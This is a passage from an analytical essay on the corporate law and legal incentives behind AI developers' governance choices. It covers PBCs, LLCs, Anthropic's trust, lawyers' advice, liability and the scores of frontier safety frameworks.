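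The delay is roughly what we would expect from the 100-company example. Scott and colleagues describe a collective action problem, in which parties fear that the market will react badly to a change nobody else has made. *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019) found that widespread change depends on industry-wide events which signal that other lawyers are likely to revise their clauses too. Such an event can prompt enough parties to change together to pass the threshold, so nobody has to go first. Large law firms also seem to speed up the change.

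However, the *pari passu* episode is much better evidence that terms stick than of why they do. Gulati and Scott concluded that no existing theory explained their findings, and they blamed commercial pressures inside large law firms instead. The later work also casts doubt on the network explanation. In a random sample of sovereign bonds, Scott and colleagues identified 17 kinds of harmful departure from the standard wording, some apparently deliberate and others plain mistakes. If investors punished every unusual term, lawyers shouldn't have been able to include these. The researchers also interviewed 31 experienced lawyers, whose explanations often conflicted.

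*Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1997) provides more direct support. It examines event-risk covenants, clauses that became common in company bonds in the late 1980s to protect lenders against events such as a debt-funded takeover. It found moderate to strong support for learning or network effects, and for switching costs. The banks that sold the bonds also significantly influenced which terms companies chose, so even here the companies weren't judging the terms entirely on their own.

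Klausner's evidence on charters is closer to the AI case. He read 310 charters of companies that went public in the mid-1990s, and more than 300 others for a study of companies that split off from their parents. He found that the charters varied significantly only in their takeover defences, and even those were standard. Experts had recommended plenty of other improvements, such as independent boards. Many companies adopted them, but as policies that managers could later change rather than in their charters.

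Klausner thinks that even if one charter suited every company, some would have written the newer ideas into their charters unless something had stopped them. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a company may leave a commitment out of its charter so that it can drop the commitment later. An AI developer that publishes a safety policy but never puts it to a shareholder vote could have the same motive, and if it does, more case law would not lead it to hold that vote.

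### The standard start-up package

The standard choice for an American start-up is a Delaware corporation with a charter adapted from the NVCA's model. Klausner cites a study by Robert Daines of more than 6,000 companies that went public between 1978 and 2000. About half had incorporated in Delaware, and the share rose to over 70% in the second half of the period. Of the companies that incorporated outside their home state, 95% chose Delaware. Delaware's courts have decided so many disputes between directors and shareholders that lawyers elsewhere also rely on their rulings.

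The limited liability company (LLC), which OpenAI used until 2025, is the main alternative that start-ups avoid. Weiss cites an estimate that only about 5.8% of American start-ups between late 2013 and 2020 were LLCs. An LLC normally pays no income tax, and its owners include its profits and losses on their own tax returns. Venture funds dislike this because it might force their tax-exempt investors to report to the American tax authorities. LLC owners also miss out on a valuable tax break for people who sell shares in small corporations, and it is harder to give employees a stake. An LLC would probably have to convert into a corporation before going public. Start-up lawyers have less experience with LLCs, and they would have to rewrite much of the NVCA's model charter to fit one.

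Tax probably explains less of start-ups' preference for corporations than founders assume. An LLC can choose to be taxed as a corporation, which should remove some of the difficulties. Kahan and Klausner mention start-ups' uniform choice of "tax-disadvantaged forms", meaning corporations, among standard terms that look like mistakes. OpenAI raised billions of dollars through an LLC, though few start-ups have such eager investors.

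### What a PBC lacks

A public benefit corporation (PBC) departs much less from the standard package. Ordinary corporate law governs it except where special rules apply, such as those on directors' duties. It can therefore issue the usual preferred shares, give investors the usual vetoes and rely on most of Delaware's existing case law.

That case law gives no guidance on how a PBC's directors must balance their duties. Suppose a PBC's board holds back a model for safety reasons and gives up $2 billion in revenue. The statute requires the directors to balance three interests but gives none of them a fixed weight. A shareholder might argue that $2 billion was far too much to give up or, if the board had released the model, that the directors had ignored the public benefit. Weiss points to a lack of cases that interpret these duties, so directors can't be sure how much protection they have.

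The shortage tends to perpetuate itself, because few PBCs means few disputes for courts to decide. Suing is also hard, because shareholders of a Delaware PBC can bring a claim over the balance only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares, according to Farrell Fritz's *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a law firm's commentary on xAI's use of the benefit form. At a private company worth $500 billion, that means $10 billion of shares. Weiss adds that investors in start-ups seldom sue directors anyway, since it would damage their reputation with other founders. But if a lawsuit is so unlikely, uncertainty about its outcome is a fairly weak reason to avoid the form.

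PBCs were rare before the current AI boom. The best count, which Weiss cites, is from a 2021 study by Michael Dorff and colleagues. They found 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, while venture investors made about 50,000 investments overall. That suggests a PBC share of about 1.4%, which is slightly too high because some of the 707 came from other kinds of investor. The study also counted investments rather than companies, so a PBC that raised money three times appears three times.

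Good counts of listed PBCs are harder to find. The insurance start-up Lemonade went public as a PBC in 2020. When shareholders have asked public companies to become PBCs, some have objected, citing the same legal uncertainty.

### Whether AI developers can afford to be different

A frontier developer can easily pay for an unusual structure. A Yale law professor and lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, among others, helped Anthropic with its trust, which it adopted as part of a funding round that raised $450 million. Any legal fees must have been trivial by comparison. Companies in other industries have also commissioned unusual charters when they had unusual problems. Klausner's examples are United Airlines, as it came out of bankruptcy, and MasterCard, which went public in 2006 with a structure that combined its member banks with outside shareholders.

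But even parties who can pay for custom drafting can't buy a new clause the twenty years of court rulings that a standard one may have. *Pari Passu Clauses as Skeuomorphs* (Baird, 2017) describes the trillion-dollar sovereign debt market as "a sandbox in which only adults play", yet even these sophisticated parties left the *pari passu* clause unchanged. Uncertainty about how a court will rule also costs more when larger sums are at stake.

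The comparison with bonds is imperfect, however, because bonds have to trade easily among many anonymous investors who won't study each contract. A private AI developer can explain to its main investors how its trust works. It should therefore face less pressure to look normal than a bond issuer does, though that pressure should grow as the company prepares to list its shares.

Timing may matter more than cost. Founders usually file their charter before they have raised much money or have much reason to think about who should control a powerful model. By the time they can afford something better, investors have bought shares on the standard terms, and the switching costs described by Bebchuk and Roe apply. A developer can still change course, as Anthropic did when it adopted its trust two years after it was founded, but Anthropic had already chosen investors who were unusually worried about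 AI.

The PBC may be turning into a standard of its own among AI developers. When xAI raised $5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, Farrell Fritz described it as a benefit corporation and called the form "far from unusual for an AI startup". A few very large companies may do more to familiarize lawyers and investors with the PBC than hundreds of small ones. But Farrell Fritz had only three examples, including OpenAI's plan to convert and xAI itself, which had already dropped the form. Even if the PBC became the default, it would do little to make directors favour safety.

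Stronger designs don't have the same advantages. The PBC comes ready-made in a statute, which later amendments have made easier to use, but a company that wants a trust to elect its directors has to work out most of the details itself. Klausner's preferred remedy is for legislatures to offer menus of structures that a company can adopt by naming them in its charter. He notes that companies readily choose takeover defences that a statute offers but hardly ever invent their own. A ready-made mission guardian might similarly attract some developers that would never design one themselves.

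A governance structure's history can also discourage companies from adopting it. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove, because the only two companies with such guardians, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, both went through very public crises. A court ruling or two in the guardians' favour would be unlikely to outweigh those crises for most investors.

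Unfamiliarity explains the lack of safety vetoes less well than it explains the lack of other safer structures. Adding a veto would change little else in a standard charter, and start-up lawyers wouldn't have to learn a new legal form. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, safety vetoes should be at least as common as PBCs, but OpenAI is the only frontier developer known to have anything close to one. Founders who wanted a safety veto would still need their lawyers to recommend it and their investors to accept it.

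## Why lawyers advise against unfamiliar structures

Founders largely rely on lawyers to tell them which structures exist and how risky each one is, but lawyers don't face the same risks as their clients. The company may blame a lawyer for recommending a novel structure that fails, while the founders get most of the credit if it works. A standard charter is safer for the lawyer even when it turns out badly, because most other start-ups have the same one and the company is unlikely to question the choice.

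### A lawyer's calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. An unfamiliar structure has a 95% chance of gaining an AI developer $20 million, perhaps because cautious customers sign up, and a 5% chance of costing it $50 million, perhaps through a long dispute among shareholders. The developer's expected gain, in millions of dollars, is:

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 50 = 19 − 2.5 = +16.5

The lawyer gets none of this gain. If the structure fails, he loses a client worth $2 million to him, so his own expected result is:

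0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 2 = −0.1

The lawyer loses $100,000 on average by recommending the structure and nothing by advising against it. If he acts in his own interest and advises against it, and the developer follows his advice, the developer gives up an expected $16.5 million.

Making the structure less likely to fail would do little to change the lawyer's advice. The developer would gain on average as long as the chance of failure stayed below about 29%, but the lawyer would lose at any chance above zero. If better drafting cut the chance from 5% to 1%, he would still lose $20,000 on average. Giving him a small stake in success would do much more. At a 5% chance of failure, a payment of about $105,000 if the structure worked, or roughly half a percent of the developer's gain, would offset his average loss.

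Fees can also discourage lawyers from suggesting unfamiliar structures. A custom structure takes far longer to design than a standard charter, and a lawyer who earned more than $100,000 in profit from the extra work would have a reason to recommend it. A large AI developer can easily pay that much, but new founders usually can't. Lawyers therefore have the least reason to suggest an unusual structure when a company is new, which is when it would be easiest to adopt.

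Lawyers have professional duties to their clients, and one who rejected every new idea would lose business, so their caution may be sincere. A lawyer who has never worked on a purpose trust can't estimate its chance of failing and may well assume the worst. Some structures would also benefit the public but leave the company worse off, and a lawyer who advises the company against one of these may be serving it well.

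The legal advice that AI developers receive is confidential, so there is almost no direct evidence about it. The public record consists mainly of the reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave for their structures, and an article by lawyers who worked on Anthropic's trust. Weiss, writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute, considers two companies too small a sample for general conclusions. The claim that lawyers hold back safety governance at AI developers is therefore an inference from how lawyers have behaved elsewhere.

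### How much the choice of lawyer matters

The most useful evidence concerns takeover defences, which are terms that make it harder for a buyer to gain control of a company against its board's wishes. In *Explaining Variation in Takeover Defenses*, Coates (2001) examined 357 companies that went public in the 1990s and found that many had defences, which varied widely. The characteristics of a company's law firm explained more of this variation than traditional theories did. Traditional theory predicted that companies would go public without defences, because defences shield managers from shareholders and so should lower the price that the original owners get for their shares.

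Companies that hired larger law firms with more takeover experience adopted more defences against being acquired. Clients of Silicon Valley lawyers had almost none in 1991–92, but by 1998 they were as likely to have them as other lawyers' clients. Coates concludes that lawyers determine key terms of the deal between a company and its shareholders, and that their interests differ from those of the owners who hire them.

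In an earlier version of the paper, which used 320 of these stock-market listings, Coates (2000) argued that most of the missing defences would have helped those owners, and that some lawyers had failed to say so. Later evidence fits this fairly well. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2021) found that companies with takeover defences tend to be worth more than others while they are young but less as they age, partly because companies rarely remove the defences. A lawyer's advice before a listing can therefore affect a company long after the reasons for that advice have gone.

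The law firms may have had less influence than these results suggest. A founder determined to keep control may choose a firm known for takeover work, in which case the founder's preferences explain both the choice of firm and the defences. *Corporate Legacy* (Schwartz, 2015) argues that founders adopt defences partly because they want the company to outlive them. Founders' preferences are a weaker explanation in Silicon Valley, where founders would have had to become much keener on defences within about seven years. That is possible, since the companies going public in 1998 were different from those of 1991.

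Coates's results are better evidence of ignorance than of the fear of blame in the example above. Clients of the most experienced lawyers departed furthest from the default rules, and the other lawyers apparently caught up once they learned how. If ignorance is what holds lawyers back, they might start recommending safety governance designs as they become more familiar with them. But takeover defences protect the managers who hire the lawyers, so managers had a good reason to ask for them. Most managers have no comparable reason to ask for a mission guardian, who could overrule them.

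### Exaggerated legal threats

Lawyers can also influence companies by overstating a risk. American employers could traditionally dismiss workers without giving a reason, but courts in many states began to let some workers sue on the theory that their employer had implicitly promised to dismiss them only for good cause. In *Professional Construction of Law*, Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992) estimated the risk of these suits from published court cases in six states and compared it with how articles in journals for lawyers and personnel managers described it. They found a "striking disparity", with the journals describing a much greater threat than the cases supported.

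Their estimate probably leaves out some of the cost, because employers settle many disputes before a court publishes anything, and even a weak claim costs money to defend. States adopted the doctrine at different times, so Autor, Donohue and Schwab, in *The Costs of Wrongful Discharge Laws*, could compare changes in employment between states that had adopted it and states that had not. They found that the doctrine lowered the share of the population in work by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. So employers responded to the doctrine, but we can't tell from this result whether they were reacting to the cost of actual suits or to alarming advice.

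Edelman and colleagues thought exaggerated warnings encouraged employers to adopt new practices. Exaggerated fears about duties to shareholders could likewise push an AI developer towards an unusual structure. Weiss thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both overestimated the danger that an ordinary corporation's duties to shareholders posed to their missions. If he is right, excessive legal caution helped to produce the two best-known safety governance designs in AI.

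A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a PBC if he mainly fears that shareholders will sue an ordinary corporation for being too careful, or an ordinary corporation if he mainly fears how a court will treat a PBC.

### Why founders choose or avoid the PBC

In the most direct study of why founders adopt the PBC, *Why Public Benefit Corporations?* (2016), the law professor Michael Dorff interviewed executives at 25 benefit corporations in Delaware and elsewhere, along with people involved in writing the Delaware statute. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016), he reports that some founders wanted legal protection when they gave up profit for the public good, especially if they sold the company. Others hoped the form would help attract customers, employees or investors. But most mainly wanted to express their values and perhaps inspire others to imitate them.

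These interviews suggest that fear of lawsuits is a secondary reason for choosing a PBC. They provide much less evidence about why founders avoid it, because every company where Dorff interviewed someone had already adopted a benefit form, so the sample excludes founders whose lawyers talked them out of it. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021), which counted 707 investments in PBCs, suggests that the form will not be widely used until more companies and lawyers know it. This is plausible, but the conclusion comes from investment data, not from observing lawyers advise clients.

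Dorff's 2024 book for founders and investors lists the drawbacks of becoming a public benefit corporation. *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations* (McDonnell, 2026) summarises them, including more complicated governance, regular reports on the mission, uncertainty about a new statute and some risk of being sued. Dorff considers a lawsuit extremely unlikely, and he thinks many companies do little or nothing about the reports. This list gives founders no strong legal reason to avoid the form.

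Law firms' published guidance on the PBC is mixed. Mintz's *Is a Public Benefit Corporation Right for Your Mission-Driven Business?* (2022) contrasts the well-developed law on ordinary corporations with the relative newness of the PBC. Lowenstein Sandler's *Profit With Purpose* is more enthusiastic and describes the PBC as often the best fit for fast-growing start-ups with a social mission. Neither is good evidence of what lawyers advise in private, since a firm that publishes a guide to PBCs presumably hopes to attract clients who want to form one.

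Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) assembled data on every Delaware PBC and found that PBCs raise venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary corporations. This is partly because some investors care about social goals, and PBC founders may also differ from other founders in ways that appeal to investors. Still, a lawyer's blanket warning that PBCs struggle to raise venture capital would look out of date.

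McDonnell objects that the PBC's low legal risk makes it less useful. Sincere founders want to convince employees, customers and investors that they are committed to the mission. A promise that people could sue over would help, but not much if the lawsuit is almost certain to fail. Dorff similarly noted in 2016 that a charter clause can remove any extra liability the PBC form creates, but that it also weakens the company's claim to be different. A lawyer who does his job by protecting the directors may therefore leave the founders with a weaker commitment than they asked for.

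### What Delaware law allows

Delaware law gives directors who care about safety a good deal of protection, but how much depends on the company's legal form and the reasons they give for their decisions. The table compares three decisions. It assumes that the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, and that the LLC's operating agreement requires its managers to put safety ahead of profit.

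| Decision | Ordinary corporation | PBC | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a model because an accident could ruin the company | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Delay a model while admitting that shareholders will lose by it | At risk | Safe unless clearly unreasonable | Safe |
| Sell the company for cash to a safer buyer who offers less | At risk | Safe unless clearly unreasonable | Safe |

In an ordinary corporation, the business judgment rule protects a board that delays a model to avoid a ruinous accident. According to Weiss, a shareholder who challenged the delay would have to show that the decision was utterly irrational or that the directors acted in bad faith, by intending harm or deliberately neglecting their duties. Directors can nearly always point to the lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity that an unsafe model might bring as reasons for the delay.

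Even the most famous case against socially minded directors was only a partial defeat for them. *A Tall Order* (Brakman Reiser, 2026) recounts how Henry Ford tried to justify both lower dividends and a larger business on humanitarian grounds. In 1919, the Michigan Supreme Court rejected his argument about dividends but let him expand. After reviewing this and the later Delaware cases, Brakman Reiser sees little risk that directors who pursue their values will be sued, let alone lose.

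The protection is weakest for candid directors. Weiss cites scholars who think courts can't in practice enforce the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth unless directors openly admit to ignoring it. In *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 dispute over the classified-advertising site Craigslist, the Delaware Court of Chancery said that a for-profit corporation "is not an appropriate vehicle for purely philanthropic ends" when other shareholders want a return. A sensible lawyer would therefore tell directors to record a business reason for every safety measure. But this may not help when the harm would fall almost entirely on outsiders, because there is then little or no business reason to record, and these are the decisions for which a safety governance design is most needed.

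A company can reduce the remaining risk through waivers. A Delaware charter can excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Shareholders can also promise not to bring certain claims by signing a covenant not to sue. Start-up investors commonly sign one when they agree to go along with a future sale of the company.

In *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023), the Court of Chancery accepted that such promises can be valid even when they cover the duty of loyalty, but only if they are reasonable and address a specific transaction. They can't excuse an intentional breach. Weiss suggests that an AI developer could ask new investors to waive all future claims about its judgment on safety. That seems optimistic, because a promise covering every future safety decision isn't limited to a specific transaction, and it wouldn't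 protect directors who knowingly sacrificed shareholders' money.

An LLC offers the most certainty because its operating agreement can remove managers' fiduciary duties or require managers to put safety first. Either way, managers don't have to disguise a safety decision as a financial one. The choice between the two clauses matters a great deal, because removing the duties protects reckless managers as well as careful ones whose investors want more profit.

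The statute treats directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) as having properly balanced competing interests if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if someone of "ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. Weiss considers this close to the business judgment rule. Dorff read it in 2016 as slightly stricter, because it seemed to make directors liable for unreasonable decisions and not just irrational ones. He also noted that PBC directors have a new duty to consider other people's interests, which gives shareholders something new to sue over. So a lawyer could reasonably have warned that a PBC might increase liability. But Weiss notes that there is no reported case of shareholders suing in Delaware to enforce a PBC's mission.

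### Where the caution is justified

Weiss's argument that lawyers and founders overestimate the danger from shareholders is persuasive for everyday decisions about a start-up's products. He accepts that it is weaker when the company is for sale. Under the 1986 *Revlon* decision, directors who are selling a corporation for cash must generally try to get the best price, because shareholders have no later chance to benefit.

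Suppose one bidder offers $50 billion for an AI developer and plans to close its safety team, while another offers $45 billion and would keep the team. According to Mintz, the directors of an ordinary corporation might have to accept the higher offer, but the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could choose the lower one because it suited the company's public benefit. A founder who expects to sell one day therefore has a practical reason to choose a PBC, and a lawyer who says the form is only a label would be giving poor advice.

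Weiss also relies on venture investors' concern for their reputation with founders. He says they hesitate even to criticise founders in public. Most of the start-up disputes that do reach court concern funding rounds or sales, where investors' interests conflict and losses are easy to measure. In *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich*, for example, a venture firm sued over the sale of a start-up. But the argument covers only private companies. Once a developer lists its shares, it will have shareholders who don't care what founders think of them. They may also sue over the developer's public statements about safety.

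Lawyers have a stronger case when they warn that a clause is untested. Experts disagree about whether an ordinary corporation's charter can put a social goal ahead of profit. McDonnell thinks Delaware courts would enforce such a clause. His strongest argument is that Delaware's nonprofits use the same corporation statute as its businesses, and nobody expects them to maximise shareholders' wealth. Dorff seems sceptical, while Brakman Reiser thinks a company could probably adopt the clause without much opposition but that enforcing it would be difficult. Given this disagreement, a lawyer can't honestly promise a client how a court would rule.

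Section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation statute, which took effect in 2024, lets a company agree with shareholders not to take certain actions without the consent of a named person or body. An AI developer could use this to give an outside safety expert a veto over releases. Weiss warns that other shareholders might argue that the directors breached their duties by signing the agreement, or that they should break it and pay damages when a veto becomes too expensive. He expects such claims to fail for the same reasons as other shareholder suits, but he found no case applying the section to an arrangement like this.

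In both examples, the lawyer would be right that the clause is untested but wrong to treat this as proof that it is dangerous. A founder needs to know what would happen if a court refused to enforce the clause. Often the company would be left with an ordinary board that is free to consider safety, just as it would have been without the clause. A founder who gave investors a lower price or gave up other protections in return for the clause would lose more.

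The law may also influence directors' choices less than they believe. Brakman Reiser thinks the belief that shareholders come first has largely prevailed inside big companies for other reasons, including executive pay tied to the share price and the growth of private equity. If she is right, better legal advice would change less than one might expect from Weiss's argument.

### When lawyers design something new

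Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the clearest case of lawyers helping to create an unusual structure. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Yale Law School professor John Morley and Wilson Sonsini partners David Berger and Amy Simmerman describe designing and drafting it as the company's outside counsel. Wilson Sonsini is a law firm that built its business serving Silicon Valley start-ups. The three also worked closely with Noah Feldman and Seth Berman, of Harvard Law School and the firm Ethical Compass Advisors.

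Their design combined a PBC, a special class of shares and a purpose trust, all of which Delaware law already recognised, so it was less novel than it first appears. The trust's power over the board would grow in stages, and shareholders had a failsafe. Morley and colleagues say Anthropic regarded the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". Careful lawyers could recommend such a new structure partly because they had limited what their client would lose if it went wrong, though the same limits made it less binding on the company.

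The lawyers also had unusually strong incentives to work on an unfamiliar structure. Anthropic could pay for custom work, and its founders wanted a structure that would commit the company to safety. The lawyers could also take some credit for the idea by publishing their account on a Harvard forum, whereas lawyers in the earlier example never get any credit. Since they were describing their own work, their article is more reliable on how the trust was built than on how well it would perform.

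Anthropic's lawyers were still writing unusual terms when the company prepared to go public, including one that few lawyers could have copied from a standard form. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes this clause, under which the founders could lose their controlling share. If the company that holds the share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share is redeemed for nothing.

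Lawyers can design new governance structures for clients who know what they want and can pay for it, so they are probably not a fixed obstacle to safety governance. Anthropic's founders met both conditions, but someone starting a company with a small legal budget and a copy of the standard charter may never learn that a purpose trust is an option, and so never ask a lawyer about it.

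## Liability and the weak uptake of commitments and audits

A developer can restrain its managers without a purpose trust or an unusual charter, and normally without a shareholder vote. Its board can set up a standing risk committee of directors and appoint a senior executive as chief risk officer, both to oversee how the company handles risk. It can also appoint internal auditors to tell the board whether the safeguards work. The company can hire outside auditors, protect whistleblowers and promise not to release a model that fails certain tests.

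Fear of liability is a more likely explanation for the absence of these checks than lawyers' unfamiliarity with them, because people can sue over a broken promise and use an audit as evidence. Banks have used most of these checks for decades, so lawyers are probably familiar with them.

### Expert support in 2023

Experts backed many of these checks before frontier developers had them. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists from AI developers, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices, and 51 specialists responded. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), outside audits of models averaged 1.8, and pausing development after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities averaged 1.6. Board risk committees and chief risk officers each averaged 1.4, and internal audit averaged 1.3. Whistleblower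 protection wasn't on the list, but one respondent suggested adding it.

Judging by public information, developers at the time seemed to have no board risk committees, chief risk officers or internal audit teams. Yet the 25 respondents who worked at developers rated the 50 practices higher on average (1.54) than those from universities (1.16) or civil society (1.36). This is weaker evidence of support inside the companies than it looks, because the researchers chose respondents for their expertise in safety and governance. Such people probably don't decide what their employers adopt, and agreeing with an abstract statement doesn't commit them to anything.

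The researchers also held a workshop where 21 participants discussed what stops good practices from spreading. Some mentioned liability, since a plaintiff could use a disclosed risk as evidence. Others mentioned competition law, the race to build powerful AI first, and developers' reluctance to give up profit unless their rivals do the same.

### What developers have adopted

By late 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, if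 the framework doesn't mention the practice, to 100%, if it meets the highest standard. Saying that the company "may consider" a practice scores lower than committing to it.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers have failed to adopt governance practices that already exist, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

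The lowest governance scores were for people and teams independent enough to challenge managers:

- Only G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, scored well for a risk committee of senior managers (90%). Nine companies scored zero.
- Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions. Eight companies scored zero for an executive risk officer.
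- Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft had the highest score, 50%.
- OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% for a board risk committee, while nine companies scored 10% or less.

Companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. But executives usually still make the final decision. No company scored above 50% for promising to stop development if it couldn't make a model safe enough. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

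These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company as large as Google presumably has internal auditors whom its AI framework doesn't mention. The evaluators' organisation, SaferAI, also helped G42 write its framework. The evaluators disclose this, but it makes G42's third place overall less convincing.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides the newest comparable ratings, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table compares the five companies that appear in both sets of ratings.

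| Company | Framework score (2025), overall | Framework score, governance | Index grade (2026), overall | Index grade, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C− |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

The two governance columns measure different things. Three of the index's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns the company's structure, so a good grade is little evidence that a company has risk officers or audits. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and some of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so they may grade harshly. This makes the ranking more informative than the letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second for governance in both columns.

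The index's recommendations point to the same weakness as the framework scores. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' approval. The institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but says Meta has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In an earlier edition of the index, the institute found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy.

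### The danger of a precise promise

American law punishes some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, even if the company didn't mean to deceive them. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements that are important to their decisions. In both cases, a broken promise is easier to prove if it was precise. A company that says "we will publish test results before every release" has clearly broken its promise if it releases a model without them, but courts often dismiss "we take safety seriously" as a slogan that no sensible investor would rely on.

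xAI provides a good example of the risk. It committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of the framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. When xAI published the final version in August, the thresholds were gone. Nobody has shown that lawyers asked for the change, and xAI may simply have wanted to avoid embarrassment. But removing the thresholds also removed a standard that outsiders could have used against the company.

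xAI softened other promises in the same revision. It had said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, and now said that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind also made its framework vaguer in 2025. One threshold had referred to AI that doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024, but the new version refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates.

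Vague statements carry legal risks too. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a share-offering document can mislead investors if the document omits important facts about how the company formed that opinion. A developer that tells investors it believes its model is safe could therefore face liability if it had barely tested the model. This risk is greater for claims about what a company has already done than for promises about the future. Developers thus have good legal reason to describe their past testing accurately, but they still take less legal risk by saying that they "may" pause than by saying that they will.

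A developer that wants to depart from a precise promise takes less risk by openly changing it first than by quietly ignoring it. In 2026, for example, Anthropic published lengthy reasons when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. But a promise that can be changed this way binds a developer only until it publishes a new version.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies must be especially careful when they go public, because investors can generally recover money from the company if the document offering shares contains an important falsehood, even if it was an honest mistake. Directors have a defence if they investigated reasonably and believed the document was true.

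Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its 2026 prospectus to risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause. The company also said that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgement call, and that it couldn't guarantee its safeguards would be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

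Liability therefore gives Anthropic a reason to be frank about what could go wrong and a reason not to promise to prevent it. But thezvi thinks the prospectus still plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

### How a risk finding becomes evidence

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. Suppose an auditor finds twelve weaknesses in a model, the developer fixes nine before release, and one of the other three contributes to an accident. A victim's lawyer can obtain the report and show that the company knew about the problem, which makes negligence easier to prove and may increase the damages. Without the audit, the lawyer would have to prove that the company should have known.

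Litigation has already made one developer's internal safety decisions public, although the case was not about an accident. Kolter's account of the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested came out in Musk's lawsuit.

Companies can protect themselves by limiting what auditors examine. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers would check whether staff had followed the required steps, not whether the resulting model was dangerous, so they would be less likely to record anything damaging. Such reviews are also cheaper and easier, so the restriction doesn't prove that Anthropic was worried about lawsuits.

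People often reply that records can help a company by showing that it was careful, which is certainly true for directors. Meson, an in-house lawyer at a New York investment bank, traces how Delaware courts have applied directors' duty to monitor critical risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice-cream company after three people died in a listeria outbreak. It did so because the board had no system for monitoring food safety, although nobody had shown that the directors had ignored a specific warning. A lower court applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety at Boeing in 2021.

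Meson writes mainly about companies that use AI, but the argument seems even stronger for companies that build it, since model safety is surely critical to a frontier developer's business. If its directors had no committee or regular reports on model safety, they would struggle to show that they had tried to oversee it.

Directors and the company don't always have the same interests. Minutes showing that the board discussed a dangerous weakness may protect directors when shareholders sue them, but may also help an injured person who sues the company. A developer deciding whether to commission an audit has to consider both kinds of lawsuit, and the injured person's could cost far more.

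Not knowing about a risk only partly protects a company from victims' lawsuits, because courts also ask what a reasonable company would have discovered, and they often look to industry practice to decide. If most developers commissioned thorough audits, one that didn't would look careless, but while few do, avoiding an audit is safer. Meson expects American courts to use a voluntary risk-management standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology as a benchmark. That would make ignorance riskier even before audits become common, but he acknowledges that courts have not yet built up a body of decisions that cite the standard.

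### The price of keeping an audit confidential

Lawyers can sometimes keep a risk report out of court through legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice. A separate rule protects material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a developer can refuse to hand over its lawyer's analysis of a weakness but cannot conceal the weakness when asked about it under oath.

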